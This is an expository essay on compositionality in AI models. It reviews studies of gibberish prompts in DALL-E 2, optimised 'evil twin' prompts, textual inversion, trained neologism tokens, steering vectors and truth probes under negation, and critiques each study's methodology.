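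The model almost always drew every object when a caption named only two or three. It was much worse at drawing relations between objects, and it often gave a property to the wrong object. In one test, the caption described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every image contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none showed more than one of the relations correctly.

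For "birds eating bugs", putting a bird and a bug in one picture was easier than showing the right one eating the other. But the model could get that right just by drawing what usually happens, since birds usually eat bugs.

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, studied the failures with matched controls. They asked for "a fish and a gold ingot", and all 12 images contained a golden fish as well as the ingot. When they removed the word "gold", no image contained a golden fish. Across six such pairs of prompts, the property leaked to the other object in 97.2% of images, compared with 15.2% for the controls. One object could also change how another was drawn. "A zebra and a street" gave a street with a zebra crossing in 10 of 12 images, but "a zebra and a gravel street" never did. Across ten such pairs, this kind of leakage occurred in 92.5% of images, compared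 with 6.6% for the controls.

The model also gave single words two meanings at once. For "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", 11 of 12 images showed both an animal and a baseball bat. Across 17 prompts with ambiguous words, both meanings appeared about 80% of the time. Rassin and colleagues chose these prompts to bring out the problem, so the rates don't apply to English captions in general. But they do show that the model could fail to combine real words as their grammar requires, though it had certainly learned the words.

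A fair test of the gibberish would therefore compare it with the same sentence in English. Suppose "birds eating bugs" in English worked in 80% of images. The gibberish for bugs worked half the time on its own, so if the strings combine as well as words do, the gibberish sentence should work about $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ of the time. It would then pass at 40%, even though most of the images would be wrong.

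The pattern of errors could be even more informative. Rassin and colleagues asked for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site". The model drew both kinds of crane, although the caption never used the word. They take this to suggest that the model maps a caption to concepts before drawing it. If so, a gibberish string that stood for the bird should also make construction cranes appear, and a string for zebras should also produce zebra crossings on streets. A string that produced the right animal only by accident would be less likely to cause these errors, which come from the English word's two meanings.

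### Words built from other words

Millière chose a meaning and built gibberish to fit it, whereas Daras and Dimakis had to wait for the model to produce gibberish and then guess what it meant. The words for "birds" in German, Italian, French and Spanish are *Vögel*, *uccelli*, *oiseaux* and *pájaros*. Joining pieces of them gives "uccoisegeljaros", which made DALL-E 2 draw birds. The pieces didn't have to match the tokeniser's divisions, since "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" worked just as well. The same method produced words for butterflies, lizards, cliffs and firefighters. The samples Millière showed for these words were highly consistent, even though they weren't selected as the best ones.

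The made-up words also worked "with some success" in sentences. Millière's examples include "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling" (a lizard eating a butterfly) and "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber" (a butterfly landing on a firefighter). Another prompt asked for a creature that was half lizard and half butterfly. Millière gives sample pictures but no success rates. Like "birds eating bugs", the first two prompts put each thing in its more likely role. Reversing the roles, as in a firefighter landing on a butterfly, would have been a harder test.

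All of these sentences use English for everything except the nouns. In the prompt about birds and bugs, for example, the verb "eating" is English. Millière notes that the prompts need English, or another language that is common in the training data, to supply the syntax. Even complete success would therefore show only that a gibberish string can fill a noun's place in an English sentence. It wouldn't show that DALL-E 2 had a hidden language, because no gibberish string served as a verb or preposition, or determined the word order.

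To stand for a concept, the string may only need to supply something that the rest of the model can combine with other words. The word "bird" doesn't combine with "eating" on its own either. But this means that a combined prompt succeeds partly because of machinery the model would have had anyway, so its success is weaker evidence about the string than it looks.

Composition also happens inside the made-up words. Millière invented Latin-sounding names that contain pieces of English words. "Flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects, "watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals, and "cutiosus adorablensis" produced cute mammals. The Latin endings seem to make the model draw an organism, and the English pieces narrow down what kind. A reader could roughly predict these results from the parts of the names, but could not have predicted what "Apoploe vesrreaitais" would produce without trying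 it.

Some made-up words had no meaningful pieces. "Valtorigiano" gave views of an old Italian town, apparently because it looks like an Italian place name. In these cases the model responds to what the whole word resembles, which can compete with the effect of meaningful pieces in other words. In DALL-E mini, a smaller and quite different image generator, "voiscellpajaraux" produced houses instead of birds, and Millière suggests the model may have responded to how French the word looks. "Farpapmaripterling" gave butterflies in DALL-E 2 and mushrooms in DALL-E mini, while "maripofarterling", made from the same source words, gave butterflies in both.

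A made-up word can therefore have the intended meaning in one model for a good reason and still lack it in another. Even someone who knows how the word was built can't tell from the string what it means in a given model, so its meaning has to be tested in each one.

### Evil twins

Language models also respond to gibberish, and researchers can study them in more detail because the weights of many are public. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with an ordinary prompt, such as "Describe the star formation process", and sampled 100 answers from a model. Then they searched for another prompt that made the same answers as likely as possible. They measured the difference between the original prompt $p^*$ and the new prompt $p$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

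$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(a \mid p^*) - \log P(a \mid p)\big]$$

Here $a$ is an answer that the model gives to the original prompt. The divergence is zero if each answer has the same probability under both prompts, and it grows as the answers typical of the original prompt become less likely under the new one.

For the prompt about stars, the search found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. When GPT-4 was asked to guess the prompt from the 100 answers, it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The garbled prompt was therefore closer in effect to the original than this sensible English question was. Many garbled prompts also worked in models not used in the search. Of 100 prompts optimised on the model Vicuna, GPT-4 gave the top rating for faithfulness to the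 original to 75 when they were run on Gemini Pro and 62 when they were run on GPT-4.

"Stars" appears in the garbled prompt, and the garbled version of "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil" and "ways". The most effective version of the search began from GPT-4's English guess, which may be one reason such words remain. The strange tokens seemed to matter too. When Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a token that marks unknown text, the output on the whole changed more for the optimised prompts than for the originals.

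They also shuffled the tokens in the original prompts and their garbled twins. With Pythia and Phi-2, nearly every original was more sensitive to shuffling than its twin. With Mistral, only a quarter were, and with Vicuna there was no clear difference.

Sensitivity to order is weak evidence of composition, because rearranging a password stops it from working, just as rearranging "birds eat bugs" changes its meaning. A string that worked as a key to one stored answer would be as sensitive to order as a grammatical sentence, and probably more sensitive to the loss of any one token. Insensitivity to order is better evidence that the parts contribute separately, although it suggests that they combine like a bag of words. To tell a sentence from a password, a researcher has to check whether changing a part changes the output in a way that fits the change.

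### Changing one token

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They took passages from Wikipedia, recorded how a language model continued them, and searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuation. They found 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B, their main model.

First they deleted tokens from each prompt for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts and removed about a fifth of all the tokens. The search has to fill ten places, so some tokens are probably only filler. The last token could almost never be removed, and it usually led into the continuation as one word leads into the next in ordinary text. For example, one prompt ended in "they" and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues".

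Then they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some had hundreds, which were often unrelated to each other. Others had only a few, which tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" and "Iran" for "Tehran". This helps explain Melamed and colleagues' result. A token may be impossible to replace with a marker for unknown text and still have hundreds of other substitutes, so its importance in their test didn't show that it had any particular meaning.

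The best evidence for composition came from replacements that changed the model's continuation only slightly. In one case, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" turned "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada". The rest of the prompt was nonsense, but the model used the city's name as it would in a normal sentence. This couldn't happen if the prompt worked only as a whole, like a password.

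To see how common such cases were, Rakotonirina and colleagues took all replacements that changed a single word of the continuation, about 3% of the total. They used word vectors to compare the prompt tokens with the old and new words. The new prompt token was more similar to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original prompt token.

This is a small effect. If a fraction $r$ of these replacements worked like the example with Phoenix and the rest were coin flips, then $r + (1-r)/2 = 0.59$, so $r$ is 18%. The true figure could be higher, because similarity between word vectors is a crude measure and would miss some sensible changes where the continuation isn't as closely related to a word in the prompt as "Toronto" is to "Canada". Still, the numbers fit Rakotonirina and colleagues' phrase "traces of compositionality" better than they fit a hidden language.

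The same tests on the original Wikipedia passages gave similar results. On average, 61% of a passage's tokens could be removed without changing the continuation, often leaving something like a telegram. Some tokens could be replaced by a few related tokens, and others by many unrelated ones. So a model's tolerance for missing or substituted tokens doesn't show that a prompt is gibberish. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that optimised prompts exploit the way language models treat text in general.

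The results of shuffling were less clear. Rakotonirina and colleagues compared continuations by BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and is 1 for identical texts. After they shuffled every token, the average score was 0.03 for the optimised prompts and 0.02 for the shortened natural ones. Keeping the last token in place raised the scores only to 0.06 and 0.03. So shuffling ruined both kinds of prompt, whereas Melamed and colleagues had found that Pythia's optimised prompts withstood it much better than natural ones.

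The two results may be compatible. Melamed and colleagues measured how far the probabilities of whole answers shifted, while Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether the model still produced much the same words. Shuffling a prompt could change the wording of the output without changing its topic. The natural prompts also differed, because Rakotonirina and colleagues had cut out everything the continuation didn't depend on. This likely made their prompts more sensitive to shuffling.

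Even when a garbled prompt produces the same output as a natural one, that is not enough to show that the model uses the same internal code for both. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that optimised prompts consist mostly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns, and that a small subset of a model's activations clearly distinguishes them from natural prompts.

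### Garbled text that answers questions

The search in the evil twins experiments selected prompts for producing particular answers, so the prompts it found might not be useful for anything else. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether garbled text could carry information that a model would use for a different task.

They began with a sentence $S$, such as a statement that a made-up company had launched a product. They shuffled its words, inserted some exclamation marks, and then changed tokens to maximise the probability that two models would translate the string back into the original sentence:

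$$S' = \arg\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here $M$ ranges over the models and $t$ over the instructions that ask for the reconstruction. The result looks like noise with some of the original words left in it.

Then they asked ordinary English questions about the garbled text. The questions hadn't been part of the search, so each pairing of a text with a question was a held-out combination. Five models that also weren't used in the search correctly answered 98% of questions about invented facts when given the original text, and 80% when given the garbled text. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 88% and 54%.

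The important control is the shuffled text with exclamation marks from which the search began, because it contains all the original words. The models answered 54% of the factual questions and 27% of the arithmetic problems correctly with this text, so a large part of their success with garbled text, but not all of it, came from words that were still there. The search recovered 26 of the 44 percentage points lost to shuffling on the factual questions (59%) and 27 of the 61 lost on arithmetic (44%).

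The arithmetic problems are the better test of composition. One says that Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. To solve it, a model has to work out which number belongs to what. The improvement from 27% to 54% suggests that the optimised strings gave the models some information about how the words fit together, as well as the words themselves.

Duan and colleagues also compared the garbled text with versions that kept only the most influential tokens. With 70% of the tokens kept, the largest open model they tested scored 24%, compared with 75% on the garbled text. But this comparison is biased in favour of the garbled text. In the example they print, the shortened version of Carly's problem omits the number 14, which is needed to solve it.

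They propose that models filter out the noise, identify the keywords and work out the right order. When they removed tokens one at a time, those from the original sentence usually mattered most. They also converted the activations in a model's middle layers into words. For a jumbled sentence about Brandon selling geckos, the resulting sequence began to put "Brandon", "He" and "sold" back in order.

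Much of this reordering depends on the question. The model's activations for the garbled and original texts became more similar as it processed the question, especially at the words related to the text. Duan and colleagues accept that garbled text might behave differently from the original in an unrelated context. When they prevented the search from using any of the original words, performance was much worse. The parts that compose seem to be mainly the leftover English words, with help from the strange tokens around them and the question. There is little sign that the strange tokens have become words of a new language.

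### Words learned from pictures

With gibberish, researchers have to infer both what a string means and whether it combines. The test would be easier to judge on codes whose meaning was already known. Researchers can create such codes by adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training only that word's embedding to have a chosen effect.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced a method for image generators called textual inversion. The user supplies three to five pictures of something specific, such as their own cat. The generator they used draws by removing noise from an image step by step, guided by a caption. To learn the new word, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to one of the user's pictures, gives the model a caption such as "A photo of S\*", and adjusts the embedding $v$ of "S\*" so that the model predicts the noise better:

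$$v_* = \arg\min_v \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y))\|_2^2\,\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy version of the picture at step $t$, $c(y)$ is the model's encoding of the caption (which depends on $v$), and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of the noise.

All the training captions are neutral, so prompts such as "an oil painting of S\*" and "S\* on the beach" are held-out combinations. Gal and colleagues show many that work. A word they trained on pictures of a bowl produced bowls with food in them. They also combined two new words in prompts for one object in the style of another. These examples show that composition is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The new word's embedding also starts from that of an ordinary word, such as "cat", so it may inherit some of that word's ability to combine with others.

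Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this more systematically in *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* and got much worse results. They joined ten learned words to 80 common nouns with "and" to make 1,600 prompts, from which they generated 16,000 images. Often the learned object appeared without the other one. For example, a prompt for the user's cat with butterflies produced the cat but no butterflies.

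Zhang and colleagues think this happens because textual inversion reproduces the whole picture, so the new word also encodes the background. Its embedding ends up far from those of ordinary words and attracts too much of the model's attention. To test this explanation, they pulled the new embedding towards those of related ordinary words during training. Their score for how likely the intended concepts were to appear rose from 0.032 to 0.121 with this change alone, and to 0.284 when they also kept each word's attention in its own part of the image. The images became slightly less similar to the user's pictures, scoring 0.73 instead of 0.78.

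So the codes reliably produced the right object but still did badly in combination. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the cause, the code for the cat also stood for whatever else was in the photographs. In that case the failure was not a false negative, because the test detected a real flaw in the code, even though pictures of the cat on its own looked fine.

Removing the background from the training pictures doesn't always fix prompts that combine learned words. *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023) describes an experiment in which textual inversion learned "ball" and "box" separately from carefully cropped pictures. It learned both well, but prompts such as "a photo of a green ball on orange box" often failed. This prompt also requires the model to give each object the right colour and put the ball on the box. DALL-E 2 had trouble with such requests in plain English, so the new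 words may not be the cause.

### Words learned from answers

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did something similar with the language model Gemma-3-4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added new words for kinds of answer, such as flattering, wrong or single-sentence answers. For each word, they collected 2,100 examples of a request ending with "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" is the new word, followed by an answer of that kind. Training changed only the new word's embedding.

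They scored the results by how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples the new word closed:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \text{base}}{\text{training} - \text{base}}$$

For example, the model's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training answers averaged 1.2. The word for single-sentence answers closed 98% of this gap. The words for flattery and wrong answers each closed 103% of their own gaps, so the model slightly overshot the training examples.

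The new words also had some effect in contexts quite unlike their training. When Hewitt and colleagues prompted the model to describe what the word for wrong answers called for, its output described answers that lacked complete, coherent or meaningful content. They then had a second model summarise such descriptions as instructions, which closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the words themselves. This suggests that the model could use the same embedding both to produce a kind of answer and to describe it.

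That evidence has a weakness, because the questions included the phrase from training, "Give me a ~concept answer". The model might have started answering in the trained style, and the summary could have been based on that style instead of the description. Some descriptions also made little sense. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, the model said the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" among its synonyms. Yet asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it made another model's answers much shorter too. An ordinary English word affected both models in a way no English speaker would have predicted, so a code can be hard to interpret without being gibberish.

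In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, one each for short answers, answers with many numbers, and answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. The combined score was 0.48 when they asked for all three properties at once, compared with 0.39 when they gave the model five examples. But the training data already included requests for two or three of these properties together, along with answers that had them. Success with the same combinations on new questions is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence about whether separate codes combine.

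A better test used five separately trained words. When a prompt asked for two of them at once, the average score was 52%. Training each word with ten different phrasings and some negated ones, for about ten times as many steps, raised this to 76%. Some of the phrasings asked for an answer that was "both natural and ~concept", so the new words had appeared in training with another adjective, but never with each other. The codes therefore combined fairly well, and how well depended a lot on the variety of their training contexts.

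A perfect score may not be possible, because the five words include one for refusing to answer and one for giving a wrong answer, and it's hard to do both. Testing the same pairs of requests in ordinary English would show how much of the shortfall comes from such conflicts and how much from the new words.

Hewitt and colleagues tried penalising embeddings whose length exceeded 1. With the varied training, this improved the average score for every other type of prompt, but the score for two words at once fell from 76% to 54%. Keeping a code's length within the normal range evidently isn't enough to make it combine, and may even make combining harder. Zhang and colleagues' findings in image generators might suggest that large embeddings are part of the problem, but they made a different change, moving the embedding closer to particular words.

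Negation gave the clearest result. In the simple training, the new words had appeared only in requests for the kind of answer they named, never after "not". Hewitt and colleagues then asked for answers that were "not ~concept" and scored them as 100% minus the usual score. The result was 76%, so the trained behaviour appeared at only 24% of its full strength. When they asked for the behaviour in various phrasings, the average was 75%. The 76% would mean little by itself, because a model that ignored the new word would score 100%. But such a model couldn't have reached 75% on the positive requests, and one that had merely linked the word to a kind of answer would have given that answer in both cases.

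## Steering vectors and directions for truth

The trained words in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments enter a language model as part of a sentence, which helps to combine them. Researchers add steering vectors directly to the model's activations, so no sentence helps to combine them. Any two vectors of the same dimension can be added, so the test is whether their effects on the model's behaviour also combine. If one vector makes a model answer in German and another makes its answers short, using both should produce short answers in German.

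### Early attempts

Kang and colleagues describe conflicting results from earlier attempts to combine vectors. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues injected the sum of several vectors for abstract concepts, which mostly failed because the behaviours interfered with one another. Stolfo and colleagues instead injected each vector at its own layer and got a model to follow two instructions at once, but they tried this on only one model and a small set of prompts. Cao and colleagues had partial success with two vectors at a single layer. These experiments used different vectors, models and measures of success, so it's hard to tell whether using separate layers caused the difference in results.

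### Short answers in German

Kang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly on four models from two families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. First they tried each vector alone, at four layers and five strengths. The language vectors worked best at the earliest of the four layers and the conciseness vector generally at the second. In the smallest model, they therefore injected the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4, and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6. If $f$ stands for the computation between those two layers, the activation at layer 14 becomes

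$$\tilde h_{14} = f(h_6 + 4v_{\text{German}}) + 6v_{\text{concise}}$$

They scored the answers to 70 English prompts in three ways. The language score was the share of answers that a classifier assigned to the target language with more than 95% probability. The conciseness score was the fraction by which the answer was shorter than the model's normal answer, counted in tokens. A second language model judged whether the answer was relevant and coherent. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which for scores $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

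$$H = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

A low score on any one measure greatly lowers the harmonic mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.6 but a harmonic mean of 0.24.

The combination often worked. When asked how vaccinations protect people, one model answered in about a dozen words of German that vaccines protect against infections and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The German has grammatical mistakes, which the scoring largely ignores. On average, though, the two vectors generally did worse than asking for a brief answer in the target language, and results varied a lot between languages.

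The comparison with prompting shows that the model can do both things at once, a control that the experiments on gibberish words in DALL-E 2 lacked. But the comparison doesn't isolate composition, because a vector that is weaker than a prompt on its own will probably be weaker in a pair too, even if combining it with another vector doesn't reduce its effect.

Comparing the pair's score with the scores for single vectors can also mislead. Suppose relevance and language both score 0.9 and conciseness scores 0.6, whether the vectors act alone or together. The harmonic mean is 0.9 for the language vector, 0.72 for the conciseness vector and 0.77 for the pair. Adding the conciseness vector to the language vector therefore lowers the score, even though the two don't interact. A better measure would be how much each separate score changes when the other vector is added.

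Even that could go wrong, because some languages need more tokens to express the same thing. If the normal answer has 200 tokens and a short answer takes 40 tokens in English but 80 in Korean, the conciseness score is 0.8 in English and 0.6 in Korean, even though both short answers have the same content. Kang and colleagues suggest that such effects may explain some of the variation between languages.

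### Tuning the layer and strength

Kang and colleagues chose a layer and strength for each vector based on the results for single vectors, so the pair was still a held-out combination. Using the results for pairs could have made the test too easy. Choosing these settings from single-vector results makes the test fairer, because a vector at the wrong layer may do nothing even on its own, and its failure in a pair would then not be evidence about composition.

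Searching for the settings that worked best for the pair would have made the test much weaker. With 20 settings for each vector, the pair has 400 combinations. If each combination had an independent 1% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 98% of the time.

Tuning each vector's layer and strength also narrows the conclusion. A pass shows that the German vector combines with the conciseness vector at those settings, but not that it makes the same contribution everywhere.

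The strength also matters because too strong an intervention can make the model's answers worse. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested vectors for 50 behaviours one at a time, at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the target behaviour generally became more pronounced and then less so, while the answers steadily lost coherence and relevance. Adding a second vector also increases the total size of the intervention. Two vectors of length 6 at right angles have a sum of length 8.5, which could be large enough to degrade the answers regardless of what the second vector represents.

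If adding a conciseness vector to a German vector makes the model's answers incoherent, a researcher could check whether the intervention was too large by replacing the conciseness vector with a random one of the same length. If the answers are still incoherent, the original pair may have failed because of the size of the intervention and not because German and conciseness conflict. Lowering both strengths isn't a complete solution, because the effects of small enough changes add up whatever the vectors represent.

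### Vectors at right angles

Kang and colleagues conjecture that steering vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between the language and conciseness vectors was close to 0 at most depths but slightly positive in later layers, especially for languages that need more tokens. Another pair was closer to right angles and did beat prompting on average in all four models. They call their evidence preliminary and note that the relationship between the vectors' angle and how well they combine isn't perfect.

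It's also odd that the overlap appears in the later layers, since both vectors were injected earlier. The overlap isn't between the two vectors that were injected, though it might still matter if their effects persist.

A more general problem is that almost any two directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so two meaningless vectors would easily pass a check for right angles. Right angles may help codes combine, but they don't show that either code represents anything.

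Low similarity between steering directions doesn't seem to be enough for good results either. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) also found low similarity between their directions, but adding them at fixed strengths worked poorly. Simple measurements aren't much of a guide to how well even a single vector works. Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between how well a vector worked and how far apart its positive and negative examples were.

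### Letting the strength vary

Gurgurov and colleagues kept the directions fixed but let the strength depend on the context. For each attribute and layer, they trained a gate that computes the strength from the current activation $h$:

$$\alpha = w \cdot h + b$$

The gate could, for example, push less towards German when the answer is already in German. The tests, run on nine models, covered all 126 pairings of nine languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as formal, informal, funny and serious. The table shows the average scores, which are again harmonic means.

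| Method | Score for pairs |
|---|---|
| Fixed strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first in place | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

Jointly trained gates give the best result, but it is the least informative about composition because the gates are tested on the same combination they were trained on. Joint training also grows like a lookup table, with a new run for each of the 126 pairs of language and behaviour. Separate training needs only 23 sets of gates, nine for languages and 14 for behaviours.

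Joint training also changed how the vectors contributed. In one model, separately trained gates had the same sign at 71% of the layers and token positions. After joint training this fell to 39%, so in most places one vector was added and the other subtracted. Each vector's direction stays the same, but its strength and even its sign depend on its partner, so it doesn't make the same contribution in every context.

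The separately trained gates are a better test, and their score of 64.8 suggests that the directions combine moderately well. Some of the improvement over fixed strengths probably doesn't come from composition, because gates also improved single vectors by 1 to 22 points, depending on the model.

The side effects of steering show a clearer interaction. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, two of the models averaged 70.7% without steering. One fixed-strength vector lowered the average by 8.4 points, to 62.3%, and two lowered it by 29.1 points, to 41.6%. If the drops were additive, two vectors would lower it by about 17 points (assuming that steering a language and steering a behaviour lower scores about equally). With gates, the average fell by 2.6 points for one attribute and 6.8 for two jointly trained ones, which is much closer to additive.

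### Extracting a direction for the combination

All of these experiments start with single directions and add them. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead extract one direction for the combination and then ask how much of it the single directions explain.

Zai and colleagues used eight personality-like tendencies from Carl Jung's theory, such as exploring possibilities and checking logical consistency. The theory has little scientific support, and they treat it only as a convenient set of labels. They had language models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and answer a questionnaire that measures the eight tendencies. To get a direction for one tendency, they subtracted the average activation for the ten lowest-scoring characters from the average for the ten highest-scoring ones. For a pair of tendencies, they ranked the characters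 by the sum of the two scores and did the same.

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the single directions and $u_{12}$ the joint one, scaled to length one. They chose the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that made the remainder as short as possible:

$$r = u_{12} - w_1u_1 - w_2u_2$$

A remainder of length 0 would mean that the joint direction is exactly a weighted sum of the single directions. Over twelve pairs, the remainder's average length was 0.38 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 for Qwen3-8B and 0.19 for Gemma-3-4B. Using single directions for unrelated tendencies instead raised the averages to 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38. For random vectors, the length was 1.

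Squared lengths add when vectors are at right angles, so a remainder of 0.38 means that the single directions account for $1 - 0.38^2 \approx 86\%$ of the joint direction's squared length, compared with about 41% for unrelated directions. Gemma's directions are more alike in general, and for half of the pairs the joint direction was nearly a copy of just one of the single directions, so its lower figures don't mean that it composes better.

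The method could overstate composition because the same characters may appear in several groups. Suppose a model had an unrelated random code for each character, and the joint groups took half their characters from the first tendency's groups and half from the second's. The single directions would then explain half of the joint direction's squared length, leaving a remainder of about 0.71 instead of 1, even though the model had no code for either tendency. Comparing directions from groups that share no characters would remove this effect.

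It could also understate composition. Averages over ten characters are noisy, so two directions for the same tendency wouldn't match exactly if they were extracted from different characters, and some of the remainder must be this noise. Even a large remainder might not affect the model's behaviour. Zai and colleagues showed that one joint direction raised and lowered both of its tendencies in Llama, but they didn't test whether the weighted sum of the single directions would do the same.

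### Steering vectors from changes to the weights

If adding steering vectors fails, the behaviours may be incompatible, or the vectors may be poor codes for them. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by comparing steering with changes to a model's weights. They trained separate weight changes to make three models use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language. When the weight changes were added together, the models showed a requested style 78% of the time, averaged over single styles, pairs and all three at once. Adding an extra trained correction for every combination raised this only to 80%, so the weight changes combined well without it.

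They then turned the weight changes into steering vectors. If $s_k$ is the strength of weight change $k$, the vector is the rate at which the activation changes as $s_k$ increases from zero, averaged over many prompts. With these vectors, the models showed a requested style 43% of the time, or 46% with the corrections. With ordinary steering vectors, made by subtracting averages, the models did so 27% of the time.

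So the three styles are compatible, and the low scores for steering must have some other cause. The scores mix single styles with combinations, so low scores don't necessarily mean that the vectors failed to combine. Each style appears in four of the tested requests (alone, in two pairs and in the triple). A score of 25% could come from a vector that always worked alone and never in combination, or from one that worked a quarter of the time in every case. The weight changes also acted throughout the network, while the vectors acted at only one layer.

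### Training the composition itself

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained a rule for combining codes and tested it on new combinations. Their codes are new input tokens, like Hewitt and colleagues' words. They used 15 requirements that a program can check, including answering in Spanish, using 10 to 50 words, and writing in capitals.

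First, they trained a token for each requirement so that the model's predictions with the token matched its predictions with the instruction written out. Then they froze these tokens and trained one more to go between two of them and act as "and". The pairs used in this second stage came from only 11 of the 15 requirements, leaving out German, title case, answers of 70 to 90 words and answers of exactly three sentences.

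The table shows how often Qwen3-8B met all the requirements at once. In the last two columns, every combination includes at least one of the four held-out requirements.

| How the request is made | Familiar pairs | New pairs | New triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Tokens joined by the trained token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
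| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |

The trained token's score falls from 90.9% to 76.9% on new combinations because the new pairs are harder. German and title case conflict, for example, because German has its own rules about which words to capitalise. The score for written instructions falls even further on the same pairs, so the token generalises to new combinations at least as well as instructions do.

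This is better evidence of composition than the jointly trained gates provide, because a single token is used for every pair and can't store an answer for each one. The token also worked for triples after being trained only on pairs. In a 14-billion-parameter model, adding triples to the training reduced success on new triples from 68% to 64%.

But the rule isn't simple addition. The order of the tokens shouldn't matter for requests like these, yet with three tokens Qwen3-8B's success rate typically differed by 25 percentage points between the best and worst orders, compared with 18 for written instructions. The model could also already follow two written instructions at once. Radevski and colleagues started each token from the average embedding of the words in its instruction and trained it to imitate that instruction, so the tokens' ability to combine may come from those words. The tokens'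 advantage over written instructions also disappeared on some tests with Llama and Gemma models, where they did about as well or slightly worse.

In the same experiments, ordinary steering vectors met both requirements in only 0.5% of new pairs, and the output was mostly broken. This is much worse than Kang and colleagues found, but they gave partial credit for any shortening, while Radevski and colleagues required exact word counts and formats.

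### Why truth should reverse

The correct rule for combining German and conciseness isn't obvious, but for truth we know the rules in advance from logic. If "Berlin is the capital of Germany" is true, "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" must be false. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, and "A or B" is true if at least one is.

Many researchers have looked for a truth direction, along which a model's activations for true statements differ from those for false ones. They usually train a probe on simple labelled statements. If the direction stands for truth, adding "not" to a statement should reverse the probe's reading. In this test, the model has to combine the statement with "not" itself, without the researcher adding any codes together, and the probe shows whether the result is right.

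Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran the test on LLaMA-30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes trained on other topics classified science statements with 81 to 83% accuracy. On negated science statements, accuracy fell to 37 to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Training on the original science statements and negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53 to 60%.

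A probe that ignored "not" would get wrong roughly every statement it had previously got right, so its accuracy would be about 18%. The real probes did better, so "not" had some effect on their readings, but much less than it should have. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes were detecting a property that correlates with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation".

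### Building the rule into the search

Another method, Contrast-Consistent Search, doesn't use labels. It looks for a probe whose readings behave like probabilities of truth. If $p^+$ is the reading for a statement and $p^-$ the reading for its negation, training minimises the average of

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two readings add up to one. The second stops the probe from always answering 0.5.

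Levinstein and Herrmann's probes satisfied both conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%. At the last layer, the average reading was 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for statements with it, although only about half of each group was true. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", even though Levinstein and Herrmann had adjusted the activations to hide which statements were negated, as the method's inventors recommend.

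The output of a detector for "not" reverses when a sentence is negated, just as the sentence's truth value does. The search had selected for this reversal, so the reversal was not evidence of a truth direction.

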